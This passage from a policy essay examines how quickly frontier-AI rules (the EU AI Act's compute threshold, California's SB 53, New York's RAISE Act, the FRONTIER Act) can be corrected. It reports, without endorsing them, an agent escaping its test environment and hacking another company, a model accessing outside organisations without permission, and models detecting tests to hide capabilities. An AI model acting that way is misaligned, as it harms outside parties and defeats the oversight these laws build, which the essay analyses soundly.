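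That summer, two incidents raised a question about the Act's scope. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the Office had asked developers, whom she did not name, about security and outside evaluation.

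Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can act on a model before its release, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The drafters presumably assumed that a model causes harm only after release, but an agent that breaks out of a test can harm outsiders earlier. The Commission may argue that the duty to assess and reduce serious risks still covers such a model, particularly if the developer already sells an earlier version. If that argument fails, closing the gap would require a new law, because the Commission cannot amend the research exemption by delegated act. The learning lag would be measured from August 2025.

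## What does the record imply for rules on frontier AI?

The eleven completed corrections in the earlier cases had a median learning lag of 96 months, and frontier AI can change a great deal in eight months. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI system can work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments function. People could solve all the environments, while the best models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

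| Correction | Learning lag (months) | Lag in eight-month steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bank liquidity ratio (shortest) | 0 | 0 |
| EU carbon caps; section 404 audits | 36 | 4.5 |
| Median of the eleven | 96 | 12 |
| EU diesel test | 212 | 26.5 |
| US approval of metal hips (longest) | About 480 | About 60 |

The zero is a special case, because regulators revised the liquidity ratio before it applied to any bank. Once a rule was in force, even the quickest correction took more than four times as long as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

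This comparison probably overstates the problem. ARC-AGI-3 was designed around tasks that existing models failed, so scores started near zero and could rise steeply once some method worked. Better models also don't always make a rule less effective. A duty to report a serious accident within 15 days works the same way for weak and strong models. Rules become outdated quickly when they use a technical measure as a proxy for danger, because progress can make that measure less accurate.

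### The EU's computing threshold

The AI Act contains a stand-in of this kind. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The measure is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The threshold has applied since August 2025, and *Article 51*, the European Commission's online text of the provision, shows that the 2026 amendment left it unchanged.

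The same article requires the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. Suppose the AI Office found in January 2027 that several models below the threshold were as capable as models above it, and the Commission took six months to consult experts and choose a new threshold. Parliament and the Council would then have three months to object, or six if they extended the period, so the new threshold could take effect between October 2027 and January 2028.

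That would be a learning lag of 26 to 29 months, shorter than any completed correction to a binding rule in the earlier cases. But dropping the presumption would probably require a new law. Earlier corrections that required one took 74 to 81 months from recognition, and at that pace the presumption in this example would be dropped in 2033.

A fixed computing threshold gradually covers the wrong models. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, an American think tank, argues that a fixed threshold will miss new models that are just as powerful but took less computing to train, while still catching older, inefficient ones. It puts the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency at 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated about eight months for language models. The table shows how much computing a developer would need,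 at each rate, to match a model that took 10^25 calculations in August 2025.

| Date | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| December 2026 | A half of that | A quarter |
| August 2029, when the Commission must have evaluated the Act | An eighth | 1/64 |
| August 2033, after a lag of 96 months | 1/64 | 1/4,096 |

Spending on training is also rising, so firms well behind the leaders will cross the threshold too. Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model is dangerous because it has a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. If it is dangerous because it is far ahead of everyone else's defences, the threshold should rise with the frontier. Article 51 supports both readings, since it mentions both algorithmic improvements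 and the state of the art.

The Commission can also respond more quickly by designating a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. This is workable because few companies train such models. But developers only have to notify the Commission about models that meet the Act's test, so it will know least about the models it might need to designate.

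The phrase "when necessary" is the weak point because it sets no date, and the review clause for the EU's diesel test had none either. A preset trigger would help. For example, once the panel finds that a model below the threshold matches one above it, the law could require the Commission to propose a new threshold or publish its reasons for keeping the old one within 60 days.

### State laws in the United States

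California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has bound developers since January 2026 and is staged by size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU threshold, must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of risks from their internal use of models, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation.

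By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of official reports, lists no end date for this duty. But only the legislature can change the definitions. An earlier version of the bill, SB 53, would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power, along with a requirement for independent audits from 2030, to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

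California has therefore scheduled the study, but any correction must go through the ordinary lawmaking process. The study may also miss the incident reports, which a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services, collects. That office's first summary is due from 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for the first recommendations, so the recommendations will not draw on the reports unless the two agencies share information beforehand. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments only until 1 June 2026, before the lab incidents of that summer.

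Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewrite moved the effective date from 90 days after the act became law to 1 January 2027. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewrite copied many of California's definitions. Unlike earlier drafts, the final act does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. New York deferred and revised its rules without new evidence, since nobody had yet studied how the duties worked.

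New York's review provisions are stronger than California's in one respect. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services power to write regulations, including ones that add reporting duties, and charges large developers for its running costs. From 2028 the office must report every year on incidents and recommend any changes to the law, so the same officials will read the incident reports and suggest corrections.

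Illinois staged its frontier AI law by date. Whistleblower duties and disclosure to the state begin in January 2027, and frameworks and audits follow a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). No other state requires independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors will have about 18 months from the law's signing to prepare, but the EU's medical device certifiers needed far longer on average just to get designated.

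### The federal proposals

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a new official in the Department of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and would require a yearly review of those requirements. The official would also review the size and computing thresholds every two years, but could only raise them. The official would have to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account, although such advances are a reason to lower a computing threshold. If a small model turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have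 to pass a new law to cover all models of its kind. The limit is defensible because it stops an agency from extending its own powers to ever smaller firms, but it also prevents the official from correcting a threshold that proves too high.

| | Duties begin | Computing threshold | Who can change the threshold | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2025 | 10^25 | Commission, by delegated act | Whole Act by August 2029 |
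| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 10^26 | Legislature | Definitions, yearly from January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10^26 | Legislature | Whole act, yearly from January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frameworks a year after enactment | 10^26 | Commerce official, upwards only | Framework rules yearly, thresholds every two years |

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A June draft by the same lead sponsors would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Such an expiry date would force Congress to look at the results, but the summary of the July bill doesn't mention one.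 A Senate draft in September also combined an override of state laws with new federal powers, including one to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Overriding state laws would deprive regulators of some evidence, but less than one might expect. The same few companies must follow all three state laws, which together already amount to a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A company that hires auditors to comply with Illinois's law will have audited models in California too, so comparing the states would reveal little about whether audits work.

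### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for frontier models are one of three tracks described in Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A month before the start, Yoo's (2025) *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the Ministry of Science and ICT had refused to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement. The government will hold back fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year, according to Yoo's (2026) *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes the ministry as wanting an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

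The grace period is a mild form of deferral. Firms are nominally bound, but the regulator is not investigating them, so it gives up much of what it could learn from a binding first stage. Firms' questions to the government's support desk will show which duties they misunderstand, but not which ones they ignore. However, much of the detail is in an enforcement decree, which the government can revise without a new act. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* went through about six weeks of public comment in late 2025, and later corrections could be quick if the ministry had evidence to work from.

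### Conditions that carry over

Early reporting duties are the practice that transfers best to frontier AI. They helped regulators notice mistakes quickly in the carbon market and in company auditing. Developers already record test results and incidents, so reporting them costs little compared with most safety measures. Changing a framework duty later is also cheap. A California developer writes its own framework and must review it every year, so it has no expensive equipment built around one legal text.

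Amendable numbers also carry over to frontier AI, as long as they can be both raised and lowered. It is less clear that scheduled reviews do. The US air quality reviews had publicly funded research to draw on, whereas California requires its Department of Technology to assess recent evidence but does not order any new research. New York's charge on developers could pay for some, although the act mentions only the cost of running the law.

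Preset triggers, such as the one in the EU's carbon market reserve, require action when a checkable condition is met, without a separate decision to act. The FRONTIER Act contains a cruder version. The Department of Commerce would license private organisations to assess the largest developers, and would have to revoke a licence if technical progress had made the organisation's methods obsolete. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Both provisions would require officials to revisit earlier decisions, which the EU's diesel law never required.

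### Where the comparison fails

Few companies train frontier models, so regulators can hardly use the better methods for learning from a staged rollout, such as randomly choosing which firms to cover or comparing dozens of firms on either side of a threshold. The small number of companies also makes it difficult to publish the evidence. California's incident summaries must be anonymous and must not reveal trade secrets, but an entry detailed enough to be useful may identify its source.

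Accident investigation is a better model for such a small industry. The National Transportation Safety Board has learned a great deal from individual crashes because it examines each one closely and publishes what it finds. With so few firms, the first rule may also simply copy what the industry already does, which would give those firms little reason to ask for a different one. Major developers had already adopted frontier frameworks voluntarily, according to the findings in SB 53. Anthropic, one of those developers, supported the bill.

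Frontier AI changes too fast for the usual evaluation methods. The Commission wants three years of data for an evaluation, but by the time it had them, most of the models in the data might be out of use. Regulators would do better to study narrower questions more often, such as whether developers' tests before release predicted the problems users later reported.

The hardest difference is that the worst harms may come without warning. Diesel fumes did their damage over many years, so a late correction still helped. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could do most of its damage in a day. In that case regulators have to learn from near misses, and California's law covers few of them. A loss of control or the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Legislators narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm, according to the California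 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Under these definitions, OpenAI probably would not have had to report its agent that broke out of its testing environment and hacked another company in the summer of 2026, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. New York's definitions are almost identical. The FRONTIER Act removes the condition of death or injury, so any loss of control would be reportable. Of the differences between the bill and the state laws, this one would probably help regulators learn the most.

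### Should regulators wait for evidence?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of proof for regulating AI leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically. Harms that have already happened are easier to document than unprecedented ones, and companies control much of the relevant information. Some opponents of frontier AI rules say that regulators should act only on solid evidence of harm, and the paper points out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s also called for more evidence to delay regulation. It argues that a government that wants evidence-based policy should first make rules that produce evidence, and it lists 15 goals for such rules.

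Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, put more faith in the ideal of evidence-based policy but reach a similar practical conclusion. They want policy to generate evidence as well as follow it, through testing before release, more openness about safety practices, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. Some of them had led the working group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up after vetoing a stricter California bill in 2024, and SB 53 grew out of that group's report.

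The two papers therefore disagree little about reporting duties. The open question is whether to impose substantive limits, such as a power to block a model's release, before anyone has shown serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

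The staged rollouts support part of the case for waiting and part of the case for acting early. Waiting helped little where it produced no information, as with the emissions of Europe's power plants before 2005. But acting early caused problems when the guess behind a rule was wrong, as with California's first electric car targets, or when the institutions needed to carry it out were missing, as with Europe's medical device certifiers.

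Weak rules can become entrenched too. The two clearest cases of lock-in, the diesel test and the American route for metal hips, were both lenient. The strict rule that outlived its reason, which required extra metal in cast parts, wasted material but put nobody in danger. If the record is a guide, a light first rule is at least as likely to stick as a heavy one, and a legislature that starts with transparency alone should not assume it can easily add more later.

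The diesel case also shows that laboratory tests can mislead regulators. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous capabilities before release. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect tests, but a model may learn to do so in training without anyone intending it. A rule that depends on laboratory tests therefore also needs evidence from models in use, just as the EU's emission limits needed evidence from cars on the road.

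### Are easily changed rules easily weakened?

The record supports this objection. In the earlier cases, regulators who could act without a legislature made all four completed corrections that eased rules for firms. The same was true of the Commission's relief from the bank trading rules and EPA's reversal on car emissions. A frontier developer with billions at stake would have a strong reason to press for a higher threshold, and a friendly official could grant one.

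However, rules that are hard to change also get weaker, often before they apply to anyone. Legislators in California and New York both dropped audits from their bills, and Congress exempted small companies from the audits under section 404. A computing threshold can also weaken even if nobody changes it. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, a fixed threshold will, after 16 months, let through models that would previously have needed twice as much computing. No official has to defend that change in public, whereas a regulator who raises a threshold has to publish a decision that others can challenge.

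A better response is to make rules harder to loosen than to tighten, which is nearly the opposite of what the FRONTIER Act would do. An outside scientific committee and a duty to give written reasons helped the US limit on fine particles survive a change of government. An AI agency might lower a threshold immediately for a limited period, but raise it only after independent scientists had published their advice.

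This protection is imperfect, because a committee's membership can change and its members can disagree, as those on EPA's committee did in 2020. Developers would also object that a threshold that falls easily makes large training runs risky to plan. The objection is fair, but advance notice would meet most of it, since the FRONTIER Act already delays any change to the thresholds by at least 180 days. That delay would be acceptable for an ordinary update, but 180 days is most of the time it took ARC-AGI-3 scores to rise from under 1% to 70.3%. Regulators would still need the power to act on a single model when a new danger is discovered.
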